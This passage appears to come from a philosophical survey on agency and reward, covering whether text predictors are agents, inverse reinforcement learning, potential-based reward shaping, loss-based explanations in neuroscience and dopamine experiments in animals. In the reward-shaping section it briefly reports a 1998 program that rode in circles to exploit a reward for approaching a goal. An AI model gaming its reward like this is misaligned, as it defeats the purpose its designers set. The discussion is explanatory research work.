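Butlin does not discuss characters, but he denies that models trained only to predict text are agents. During training, their predictions had no effect on the text they saw next. When people use a model to write a story, every word it produces becomes part of its input, but the model has never learned to use this. Even a model that looked ahead at possible sentences wouldn't be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better. On this account, the merchant's bargaining is not an action of the model.

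By contrast, Butlin imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user will respond, evaluates the conversations that could follow and chooses its words accordingly. He would count those words as actions. He thinks systems become agents gradually as they learn, so his account gives no sharp point at which reinforcement learning would turn a text predictor into an agent. It also doesn't determine whether such a model would share the goals of the characters it writes.

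Dretske's own conditions are easier to meet. Training links the model's internal states to words because those states correlate with features of the text, such as a character's wish for a low price. The model's words would then count as actions, which Butlin would see as another reason to reject the conditions. It would still be unclear whether the states indicate anything about merchants or only which words tend to occur together.

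Following Cummins's distinction, one might look for an explicit representation of the merchant's aim inside the model. Finding one would not show that the model shares the aim, since novelists represent their characters' aims without sharing them. The model may use the representation to choose words that a person with that aim would say, or to choose words that would achieve it. These two uses lead to different words when the merchant is bad-tempered, but to the same words when he is a skilled bargainer. A model allowed to write to a real horse seller in a skilled merchant's voice might well get the horse cheaply, whether or not it had a goal.

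## When saying that a system minimizes a loss explains something

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers have used it to study animals, and to train machines from demonstrations when a suitable reward is too hard to write down. But any behaviour fits at least one reward function, so finding one that fits explains nothing by itself. The same problem affects looser claims, such as the claim that a brain area minimizes some error.

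### Many reward functions for one behaviour

The easiest reward function to find that fits an agent's behaviour gives 0 for everything. Every policy then earns the same total, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Lecture slides by Martin list this among the problems with the method in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the agent's policy from worse ones. This excludes a reward of 0, under which no policy is worse than any other. But the observer supplies this rule of thumb, and nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that it picks the right reward function.

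(A constant reward other than 0 also makes every policy optimal if the task never ends, but not if the agent can end it, as in the maze with a reward of −1 per step.)

More interesting reward functions can be equivalent too. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell examined which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in slides of the same title, illustrates their result with a bicycle that moves left or right along four positions towards a goal. The reward is −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal from the last position. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 to the reward for every move to the right. The bicycle can then earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In 1998, an actual program was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away, and it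 rode in circles around its starting point.

The designer can avoid this by also subtracting 3 for every move to the left:

| Move | Original reward | With a bonus for moving right | With a matching penalty for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Right and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The general rule uses a potential, written Φ, which is a number that the designer assigns to each situation:

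added reward = discount factor × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

In the example, there is no discounting and the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A bicycle that goes from the first position to the last gains a total of 9 whatever route it takes, so the best route is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this works for any potential. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, no other kind of change preserves the best policy in every environment. So an observer who sees only the best policy can't tell whether the designer rewarded each bit of progress or only the arrival.

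Watching the agent learn may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that starts with higher values instead. Suppose an action ends the task and earns 1, and the potential is 3 before the action and 0 after it. The learner with extra rewards starts with a value of 0 for the action and receives 1 − 3 = −2, so its prediction error is −2. The other learner starts with a value of 3 and receives 1, so its prediction error is also −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, their values become −1 and 2, which are still 3 apart. The gap is the same for every action in that situation, so both learners make the same choices if they choose by comparing the values of actions.

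Reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can favour different actions in another. Suppose a lever delivers food half the time and water half the time, and a button always earns a reward of 0.5. One reward function gives 1 for food and 1 for water, and another gives 2 for food and 0 for water. The lever is worth 1 on average under both, so both favour it over the button. If the experimenter makes the lever deliver only water, it is still worth 1 under the first reward function but is worth 0 under the second, which now favours the button. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that when actions have different consequences in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign those actions almost any values.

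But an experimenter can rule out one of the two by observing what the agent does when there is only water. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining evidence from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

### Agents that may be irrational

An observer also has to assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Most methods assume that it chooses the best action, perhaps with some random mistakes. But people also make mistakes that aren't random. Skalse and Abate report that in experiments by Chan and colleagues, wrong assumptions about these mistakes led to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the assumptions improved.

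Someone might hope to infer both the agent's rewards and its mistakes from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. Many different pairs produce exactly the same policy. Take a strong chess player and let R be a reward for winning:

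| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| R | Chooses good moves for getting R |
| −R, a reward for losing | Chooses bad moves for getting −R |
| 1 for each move the player actually makes, 0 for any other | Chooses whatever earns most at once |
| 0 for everything | Makes these moves whatever the rewards are |

Watching more games would not help us work out what a player wants. A player who wants to lose but is perfectly bad at losing will win every tournament that a good player who wants to win would win.

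Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odder descriptions are no more complicated than the others. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning R into −R and reversing the planner adds almost nothing to the program. The two descriptions at the bottom of the table need little more than the policy itself, so they are about as short as any description can be. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to include many facts about bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the wrong descriptions.

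A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold only for languages they consider reasonable. They argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts of people are complex. Still, simplicity gives no reason to prefer R to −R. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation.

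An engineer who has the training program is much better able to choose between the two descriptions. The program computes a particular number and uses it to change the weights, and training on −R would have changed them in the opposite direction. Although the chess player's games fit both descriptions equally well, the history of how the player came to play that way fits one better.

### A rule that lowers a loss without following its slope

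Neuroscientists don't have such a program for the brain. At best they can measure how connections between neurons change and ask what loss, if any, the changes tend to lower. Even complete knowledge of the changes can leave the answer open, as a learner with two weights shows. Suppose the weights change continuously at these rates, where a is a constant:

rate of change of w₁ = −w₁ + a × w₂

rate of change of w₂ = −w₂ − a × w₁

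Take the sum of squares, w₁² + w₂², as a possible loss. It changes at the rate 2w₁ × (rate of change of w₁) + 2w₂ × (rate of change of w₂). When we put in the two rates, the terms with a cancel, which leaves:

rate of change of the sum of squares = −2 × (w₁² + w₂²)

The sum of squares therefore falls until both weights are 0. For example, if a is 2 and the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, their initial rates of change are −1 and −2. After a time of 0.1, the weights are roughly 0.9 and −0.2, and the sum of squares has fallen from 1 to about 0.85.

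Gradient descent on the sum of squares would move the weights straight towards 0, but this rule moves them inwards in a spiral. Unless a is 0, the rule isn't ordinary gradient descent on any function. Differentiating a smooth function by w₁ and then w₂ gives the same result as the reverse order, so under gradient descent the effect of w₂ on the rate of w₁ would equal the effect of w₁ on the rate of w₂, but here the effects are a and −a. We can also see this by going clockwise around the circle of radius 1 centred on the point where both weights are 0. If a is positive, the rule pushes clockwise with strength a everywhere on the circle. If that push came from the slope of a loss, the loss would fall by 2πa over one lap, but it must return to its starting value because the lap ends where it began.

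When a is 2, the rule also always lowers another quantity, w₁² + 2w₂². This quantity and the sum of squares are both smallest when the weights are 0, but they rank other states differently. The sum of squares is lower at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.9 than at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, while w₁² + 2w₂² is higher. The rule doesn't determine which of the two is the real loss.

It isn't even clear that anything here is learning. The same equations describe how a weight on a spring bounces and comes to rest, if w₁ is the weight's position. A physicist can use the sum of squares to prove that the weight will come to rest, but nobody would conclude that the spring is trying to reduce the sum.

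### Measuring distance differently

The two-weight rule does become a kind of gradient descent if we change how we measure distance. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that this is possible for any rule that lowers a loss, as long as the weights change continuously or in small enough steps.

The steepest way down is the direction that lowers the loss most for a step of a given length, so it depends on what counts as a long step. Return to the point where w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, with a equal to 2, and measure steps like this:

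squared length = 5 × (change in w₁)² − 4 × (change in w₁) × (change in w₂) + (change in w₂)²

| Step | Ordinary length | New length |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ falls by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| w₁ falls by 0.1 and w₂ falls by 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The sum of squares initially falls at the same rate per unit of w₁ along both steps, so the shorter step is steeper. Changing w₁ alone is shorter by ordinary distance, but the other step is shorter by the new measure, and the rule takes that step. Mathematicians call this natural gradient descent.

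At another point, the formula has to be different. Where w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, for instance, a suitable squared length is (change in w₁)² + 4 × (change in w₁) × (change in w₂) + 5 × (change in w₂)². Shoji and colleagues give a general recipe for finding such a measure from the slope of the loss and the change the rule makes. We therefore have to know what the rule does before we can construct the measure, so the measure doesn't help us predict it. It could help if we had an independent reason to use it. For example, an engineer who chooses the loss and the measure in advance can calculate every change in the weights from them.

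The theorem covers a wide range of learning rules, including those that sometimes raise the loss but lower it on average over some longer period. Shoji and colleagues apply their result to feedback alignment, a training method that some researchers consider more plausible for brains than the usual one because it sends errors back through fixed random connections. They train a small network this way to recognize handwritten digits and calculate the measure that makes its updates natural gradient descent. They think their findings support the idea that "the gradient is fundamental to all learning processes".

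This is true in the sense that a small change can lower a loss only if it goes at least partly downhill. But that follows from the fact that the loss falls, and it is true of the spring too. If a neuroscientist finds that a circuit gets better at a task, the theorem guarantees that the improvement can be described in terms of gradients, so such a description adds no evidence about how the circuit learns.

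How much we have to distort distance is more informative. Shoji and colleagues show that even the least distorted measure counts squared distances more heavily in one direction than in another by a factor of at least:

(1 + sin ψ) / (1 − sin ψ)

where ψ is the angle between the actual change and the ordinary steepest direction. For ordinary gradient descent the angle is 0 and the factor is 1. For the two-weight rule, the factor is about 1.2 when a is 0.1, and about 18 when a is 2. In a network with millions of weights, a random change would usually be almost at right angles to the steepest direction, which would make the factor enormous. So a factor near 1 would be real evidence that a circuit's changes have something to do with the slope of that particular loss.

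### Objectives as explanations of the brain

Many neuroscientists nonetheless hope to explain brains by what they optimize. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* describes a well-known example in detail, the work of Yamins and colleagues (2014) on how monkeys recognize objects. They trained artificial networks to classify objects in pictures and kept the design that did best. They used no brain recordings in training, although the brain's visual system had inspired the networks' general layout. They then showed 1,600 pictures to monkeys and recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

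The activity in the network's last layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the variation in these neurons' responses, about twice as much as the other models Yamins and colleagues tested, which they had not optimized for the task. An intermediate layer predicted about half of the variation in V4, an earlier area, more than the first or last layer did. Neuroscientists had previously tried to describe such neurons by the shapes they respond to. Yamins and colleagues instead explained the responses as the product of evolution and development, which had favoured good performance on tasks like recognizing objects.

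Supporters of this approach suggest two reasons it should work. Yamins and DiCarlo (2016) think there may be few really different ways to learn a task as hard as recognizing objects, so a brain and a network that both learn it will probably end up alike. Hasson and colleagues (2020) argue that brains and artificial networks both adjust their parameters to an objective until they fit the structure of the world, in a process much like natural selection.

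If they are right, an objective can explain a lot at once. A full list of connections in the inferior temporal cortex would show how a neuron comes to respond the same way to a chair seen from behind and from the front. The objective would explain why the cortex has connections that produce this response, and suggest how neurons that nobody has recorded would respond.

Elber-Dorozko accepts that these networks are useful for predicting neural activity. She objects to treating any ability that researchers pick out as the product of its own optimizing process. She imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain how. The radiator heats at least as well as the lightbulb and also gets hot when connected to electricity. But the scientist has missed that the lightbulb's heat comes from a thin wire inside a glass bulb because somebody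 designed it to give light.

Human chess is a similar case. Brains did not evolve to play chess, so Elber-Dorozko would be astonished if they worked like Deep Blue, a computer built to play it. People play chess with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Long practice may also produce some chess-specific machinery, but she leaves open how far learning can do this.

An ability may also be too narrow. It surely helped our ancestors to tell zebras from tigers, but a network that learned only this could label anything black and white a zebra. People also have to distinguish zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings, so they can't rely on that trick. Similarly, a model optimized only for swimming will probably look like a fish, whereas a human swimmer's body also has to walk.

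Elber-Dorozko applies this to the work on monkeys. The test pictures showed objects against backgrounds that didn't match, so that a network couldn't use the background to guess the object. Animals mostly see objects where they belong, while moving around and looking for something in particular. She thinks the ability to classify the test pictures is a side effect of an ability to see in more natural conditions, so we should expect the brain to classify them differently from the network.

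She argues that the predictions of neural activity are evidence for the network, but weaker evidence than they seem. A correlation shows only that the activity has some relation to something in the model, and many models of the same ability will pass that test. In a 2018 study with Yonatan Loewenstein, she built a simulated decision-maker that did not represent the values of its actions, yet standard methods of analysis found those values in its activity. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that ran three video games, and the results pointed to a "Donkey Kong transistor", although no engineer had designed one.

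Elber-Dorozko disputes the claim that hard tasks leave few solutions by pointing out that chess is hard, yet people and Deep Blue solve it differently. This refutes the claim as a general rule, but object recognition might still have fewer solutions than chess. Researchers could test this by training networks with very different designs on the same task and comparing how similar their solutions are.

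She acknowledges that her argument raises a problem for her own approach. Evolution could have favoured the ability to recognize tigers, to recognize animals or to see in general, and there is no principled way to choose how broadly to describe it. In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, another version of the paper, she asks instead whether the brain has a subsystem dedicated to the ability. Certain birds have such a subsystem for locating sounds, in which two areas of the brain stem compute the difference between the times at which a sound reaches each ear.

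### What the attribution needs

A loss explains a system only if it drove the changes that produced the system, meaning that changes that lowered the loss occurred, or lasted, because they lowered it. Saying that the lightbulb minimizes cold is a poor explanation because heating a room had no influence on the bulb's design, and so is saying that the spring minimizes the sum of squares, because the sum has no influence on how the spring moves.

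If the loss explains the system, a different loss would have produced a different system. The two losses must have different best solutions, since adding 5 to every loss, or a potential-based term to every reward, can leave the best solution unchanged. The loss should also predict what the system does in new cases better than other equally simple explanations, as a behavioural goal should.

An artificial network with a known loss easily meets the requirement about history, because that loss determined each change in its weights. We can also check what a different loss would do. Suppose the network gets the same input three times in training, with correct outputs of 0, 0 and 9. The best single answer is the average, 3, if the loss is the squared error, and the middle value, 0, if it is the absolute error. An engineer who knows the loss can predict this before training and confirm it by retraining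 with the other loss.

But as the red-door mazes showed, the training objective may not explain what the same network does with unfamiliar inputs. To explain that, we would also need to know something about the network's design, starting weights and training examples.

Natural selection also meets the requirement about history, but to explain a trait we have to identify which of its effects mattered. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, and for most of history the two effects occurred together. A mutation that made the heart quieter but left it pumping just as well would have done its carrier little harm, while one that weakened the pumping would have died out. So animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of the heart, but they can test predictions about traits that vary, such as whether birds lay fewer eggs where food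 is scarce. "Maximizing fitness" is less useful for explaining the whole animal, because selection could act only on the mutations that occurred, and each trait had to function in a body that also did other things, as the human swimmer's does.

For a cortical circuit, the evidence about which objective shaped its connections is weak. Young monkeys don't learn from thousands of labelled pictures, so errors in naming objects are unlikely to have changed the connections in their visual cortex. Zhuang and colleagues (2021) trained networks without labels and proposed that this was a more plausible account of how primates learn to see. If networks trained with and without labels predicted the same neurons equally well, an experimenter could not tell from the recordings which objective had shaped those neurons. The experimenter would have to find pictures for which the two kinds of network predict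 different responses, or raise animals in surroundings where the two objectives would lead to different connections.

Yamins and colleagues' network accurately predicted neural responses that it had not been trained on. However, they had not optimized any of the models it outperformed for a different task. The comparison therefore supports the idea that being good at a demanding visual task makes a network more like the visual cortex. It gives much less support to the idea that evolution and learning shaped that part of the brain specifically for recognizing objects.

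### A loss that the system does not represent

A loss can fully explain how a system came to be as it is even if the system doesn't represent the loss. The network that learned to answer 3 outputs 3 without calculating any squared errors. It would need the correct answer to calculate one, and only the training program has that.

Even a system that is still changing does not have to represent the loss. Suppose a circuit has ten thousand connections, and each one changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Together, these changes might lower some error for the whole circuit, and selection might have favoured this arrangement for that reason. The error would then explain why the circuit learns as it does, but no neuron would have to signal it. A biologist could calculate it only by adding up information from across the circuit.

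To show that a system represents its loss, a researcher would need to find activity inside it that tracks the loss, even when the loss no longer varies with the quantities it usually correlates with. That still wouldn't show that a low loss is the system's goal, because a network could track its errors only to report how confident it is. The researcher would also have to alter that activity and find that the system's choices change as they would if it were trying to keep the loss low. Animals are a harder case than most trained networks because some of the signals that drive their learning, including those of dopamine neurons, are inside the animal and could also influence what it does next.

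## Whether animals pursue their own reward signals

An animal could come to seek the dopamine activity that helps it learn, or only the food and drink that trigger that activity. These usually occur together, but researchers can separate them by changing how much the animal values the food or drink, or by producing the dopamine activity without either, and then observing what the animal does.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

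Much of the evidence about the signal comes from monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews experiments that recorded single dopamine neurons while monkeys worked for food or juice. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the burst came when the light appeared, and the juice no longer affected the firing. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing fell well below its usual rate when the juice was due.

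The temporal-difference update predicts this pattern. If the light has a value of 1 and the juice is a reward of 1, the prediction error when the juice arrives is 1 − 1, or 0. If no juice arrives, the error is 0 − 1, or −1. The light comes without warning and raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so it produces an error of 1. Schultz and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons send this error to the brain areas that predict reward, where it corrects the predictions. They thought the error could also guide choices, because an animal that repeats whatever raises the firing will tend to gain more reward.

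But a prediction error is an unlikely goal. Trained monkeys keep working for juice they fully expect, even though it produces no burst when it arrives. The neurons also respond in much the same way to a piece of apple as to a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning from this signal alone might approach food when it was thirsty. If a monkey wants juice in particular, something else in its brain has to keep track of that.

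Some recent experiments don't fit the prediction-error account easily. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, gave mice drops of sugar water at random times and measured dopamine release. If dopamine signalled prediction error, the response should have stayed level or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place, but it grew. Jeong and colleagues suggest that animals look back from an important event to what came before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Luke Coddington and colleagues (2023) argue, based on other work in mice, that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from its actions. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) defend the prediction-error account, because a version with a fuller description of the animal's situation fitted their mouse recordings better than Jeong's model did.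 In all these accounts, dopamine affects what an animal learns, so the dispute doesn't settle whether the animal also seeks dopamine.

Prediction errors also don't show that an animal consults stored values when it acts. Some researchers think the brain may adjust a policy directly, as the two-lever update did. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that such methods still depend on values but don't use them to choose actions.

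### Making a food repulsive

Another kind of experiment tests whether an animal has encoded the outcome of its action. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, so that one group came to dislike the food they had pressed for and the other came to dislike the free food. When the rats were back at the lever, with no food arriving, the first group pressed less than the second.

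Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for something, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite can explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The rats got no food during the main test, so they could not learn anything new about what pressing produced.

Suppose training had given pressing a value of 0.875. No press had ever led to illness, so the temporal-difference update would not have lowered that value, and a rat that relied on that value alone would have pressed as much as before. The rats that pressed less must have combined what they knew about pressing with what they had since learned about the food, which is good evidence that they represented a goal.

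In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and is then made to dislike them. Whether it stops pressing can't tell us if it wants the food itself or the reward signal that eating it produces. A rat that wants the food will stop once it dislikes the pellets, and so will a rat that wants the reward signal, because it no longer expects the pellets to produce it.

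If rats plan by predicting reward, their predictions can be out of date. That would explain why a rat that has just eaten its fill keeps pressing the lever at first, as Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. The rat seems to decide whether to press from a remembered estimate of how good the pellets are, and has to eat them while full to revise that estimate.

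### Pressing that becomes a habit

Long training can remove the effect of devaluation. In 1982, Adams reported that devaluing the food reduced lever pressing in rats trained for 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats trained for 500. A rat with this much training may refuse the pellet when offered it and still press the lever that used to deliver it.

Such a rat is hard to describe as pursuing either the food or a reward signal, since it has learned that this food makes it ill. Its past rewards explain why it presses, but it does not use a representation of the food to decide whether to press now. This fits the view that reward shapes a learner's dispositions without becoming its goal. A rat's pressing can also be only partly habitual. Even in the original experiments, rats with an aversion to the food still pressed a little, and Dickinson suspected that these remaining presses were habitual.

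More training does not always produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) trained rats on schedules in which food depended on the number of presses. They found that the rats' pressing remained goal-directed and seemed to become more so with training.

The way food depends on pressing may explain part of the difference. If one press in 20 earns a pellet on average, a rat that presses 40 times a minute gets twice as many pellets as a rat that presses 20 times. If instead a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press delivers it, both rats get about one pellet a minute, and a rat has less chance to notice that its presses matter. Researchers find habits more often under the second arrangement. The kind of action can matter too, since the same rat may press a lever out of habit and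 still pull a chain for the food it brings. So we can't tell from the amount of training alone whether a rat has a represented goal.

### A cue for disgusting salt

The rats in the earlier experiments had previously enjoyed the food they were working for. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a cue could become attractive when the outcome it predicted had only ever been unpleasant. A metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, and a tube in the rat's mouth then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, with another sound, came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

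After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies respond as if short of sodium, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without delivering any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third. When they tasted the salt again later that day, they mostly made the face and tongue movements that rats make in response to pleasant tastes. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution since recovering.

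A learner that stored only a value for the lever would have behaved differently. Suppose that value was −1 after training, and that salt was worth +1 to a rat that needed it. With a learning rate of 0.5, the temporal-difference update would leave the value at −1 until the rat tasted salt while needing it, then raise it to 0 after one pairing of lever and salt and 0.5 after two. Letting the rat's need amplify the stored value would not help, because −1 multiplied by any positive number is still negative. The rats must have learned that the lever went with a salty taste, and their need for sodium then changed how attractive that taste was.

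Neither the lever nor the taste had ever been rewarding, so the rats can't have approached the lever out of a habit strengthened by earlier rewards. They had also never been short of sodium, which suggests that evolution supplied the rule that makes salt attractive when the body needs it. Dopamine neurons also respond to salt differently when the body lacks sodium. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from rats in which the neurons' firing fell below its normal level when animals with enough sodium tasted salt. After sodium depletion, salt produced peaks in firing even larger than those previously seen with sugar. The reward function therefore has to depend on the state of the body as well as on what the animal tastes.

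The experiment provides less evidence about represented goals than Adams and Dickinson's. The liquid had always arrived whatever the rats did, so they had never learned to get salt by approaching the lever, and their nibbling at the metal was probably not an attempt to get it. Robinson and Berridge also accept that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the behaviour of the full rats at the food lever. A change in the body seems to alter how attractive a cue is at once, while an action learned to get an outcome may depend on an older estimate of the outcome's value.

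### Self-stimulation, wanting and liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner separated a reward signal from its usual causes by implanting electrodes in rats' brains and letting the rats press a lever to receive a brief electric current. When the electrode was in certain places, such as the septal area near the middle of the brain, the rats pressed repeatedly, but they soon stopped when the current was turned off. Schultz and colleagues note that the pathways associated with dopamine are among the best sites for such electrodes, and that rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex.

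Self-stimulation is the strongest evidence that animals pursue their reward signals, since the lever provides nothing else. But the current may just trigger the process that normally strengthens an action. The two-lever policy contains no representation of reward, yet it would also press the left lever more and more if an experimenter entered a reward of 1 after each left press. The rats stopped quickly, which suggests they weren't pressing out of a stubborn habit. However, each burst of current may have created a brief urge to press again, which would fade once the current stopped.

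The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that an animal can want something without liking it. If he is right, the rats may have pressed for the stimulation without enjoying it. Berridge and his colleagues judge liking by an animal's reactions to tastes. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they like a taste, and gape and shake their heads when they dislike one. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) combined a review of earlier work with a study of rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine. These rats no longer ate by themselves, but they still reacted normally to pleasant tastes. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine makes rewards and the cues for them attractive, but causes neither pleasure nor learning about reward.

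In a later review, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile ones. They think addiction is essentially an excessive growth of wanting, so an addict may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

If they are right, a rat might press for stimulation that it doesn't enjoy. We would also have to specify what it means for an animal to pursue its reward signals. It might seek the activity that trains it, or it might seek pleasure. It might also seek neither and only respond to the pull of a cue, which the electric current or a drug can strengthen. The self-stimulation experiments show that animals will work to produce activity in certain parts of the brain, but they don't show which of these descriptions is correct.

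### Dopamine as the trainer of a second learner

Dopamine might also help build a learner that seeks reward in its own way. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Jane Wang and colleagues (2018) propose that dopamine slowly changes the connections of the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, as an animal faces many related tasks. The activity of that area would then start to carry out its own learning procedure, which works within a single task even if no connections change. Gwern's network with a memory, which learned to switch levers, is a simple example of this.

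Wang and colleagues built an artificial neural network with a memory and gave it its previous action and reward as inputs. They trained it with a reward prediction error, which represented dopamine, then froze its weights and tested it on new versions of the training tasks. They compared the results with existing data from animals and people.

One comparison used 1940s experiments by the psychologist Harry Harlow. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The same object hid the food for six trials, and then Harlow introduced a new pair. After hundreds of pairs, the monkeys still had to guess on the first trial with each new pair, but they chose correctly almost every time from the second trial on. A rule that strengthened the rewarded choice a little on each trial would need more trials. The artificial network, with its weights fixed, also learned to choose correctly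 after a single trial.

Another comparison used recordings that Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues made of dopamine neurons in monkeys. Only one of two targets brought a reward, and the reward sometimes switched to the other target without warning. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded to the other as though it had changed too, before the monkey had tried it again. The simple temporal-difference update would not have changed the untried target's value. The prediction errors in Wang's network showed the same pattern as the monkeys' neurons.

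The monkeys' choices in Harlow's task and the dopamine recordings are data from real animals, while the network's behaviour is simulated. The simulation shows that training by prediction errors can produce a second learner that behaves much as the animals did. Nobody in these experiments observed dopamine building such a learner in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, and other mechanisms could infer that the targets had swapped. Even if the model is right, the second learner might, like Gwern's network, be following a fixed rule. For Harlow's task, "keep the object if it hid food, otherwise take the other one" would be enough.

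### What plays the part of reward in people

People pursue many things unlike food or electrical stimulation, such as a degree or a friend's happiness. One explanation is that a few innate signals provide all the reward, and people learn to value everything else because of them. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact would be innately rewarding, and progress in learning may be too. People would have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

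De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, objects that if people ultimately pursue these signals, science and love are only ways of getting them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that triggers them. People treat compulsive scrolling on a phone as a problem, and can resist it when they reflect. This is a serious objection to the claim that innate signals are people's goal, but the signals could still train people to care about science and love for their own sake. Butlin separately doubts that a single reward function describes a person, because people seem to learn values through several systems, which may use different reward functions.

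A second explanation reverses the order and treats reward as progress towards a goal. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from the way the body regulates food and water. Each need has a setpoint, the level that the body tries to maintain, and a reward is any reduction in the distance from the setpoints:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose that the setpoints for food and water are both 10, and that an animal's levels are 8 and 2. With distance measured in a straight line, as on a map, two units of water are worth far more to it than two units of food:

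| Action | Food | Water | Distance from setpoints | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 8.25 | 0 |
| Eat two units | 10 | 2 | 8.00 | 0.25 |
| Drink two units | 8 | 4 | 6.32 | 1.92 |

If the animal were hungry instead of thirsty, the figures for food and water would reverse without any new learning. Salt could become rewarding in the same way when sodium falls below its setpoint.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people add setpoints of their own, such as becoming a lawyer. A student with that goal can choose actions that bring her closer to it, such as studying for exams instead of going out, without comparing every possible future. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people filled a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in part of the prefrontal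 cortex tracked how much each choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. But because the experimenters paid for balance, someone who only wanted the money would also have tried to keep the zoo balanced.

The main difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. If people choose goals because they expect them to be rewarding, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this and say they don't know how people arrive at goals, though they mention basic needs and the influence of friends and advertising. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, examines two ways people could acquire new rewards, by association with existing ones and by learning from others. Association can explain why money becomes rewarding, but it has to begin with something already rewarding. Haas treats innate signals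 and acquired setpoints as complementary, which would avoid the circularity if the innate signals came first.

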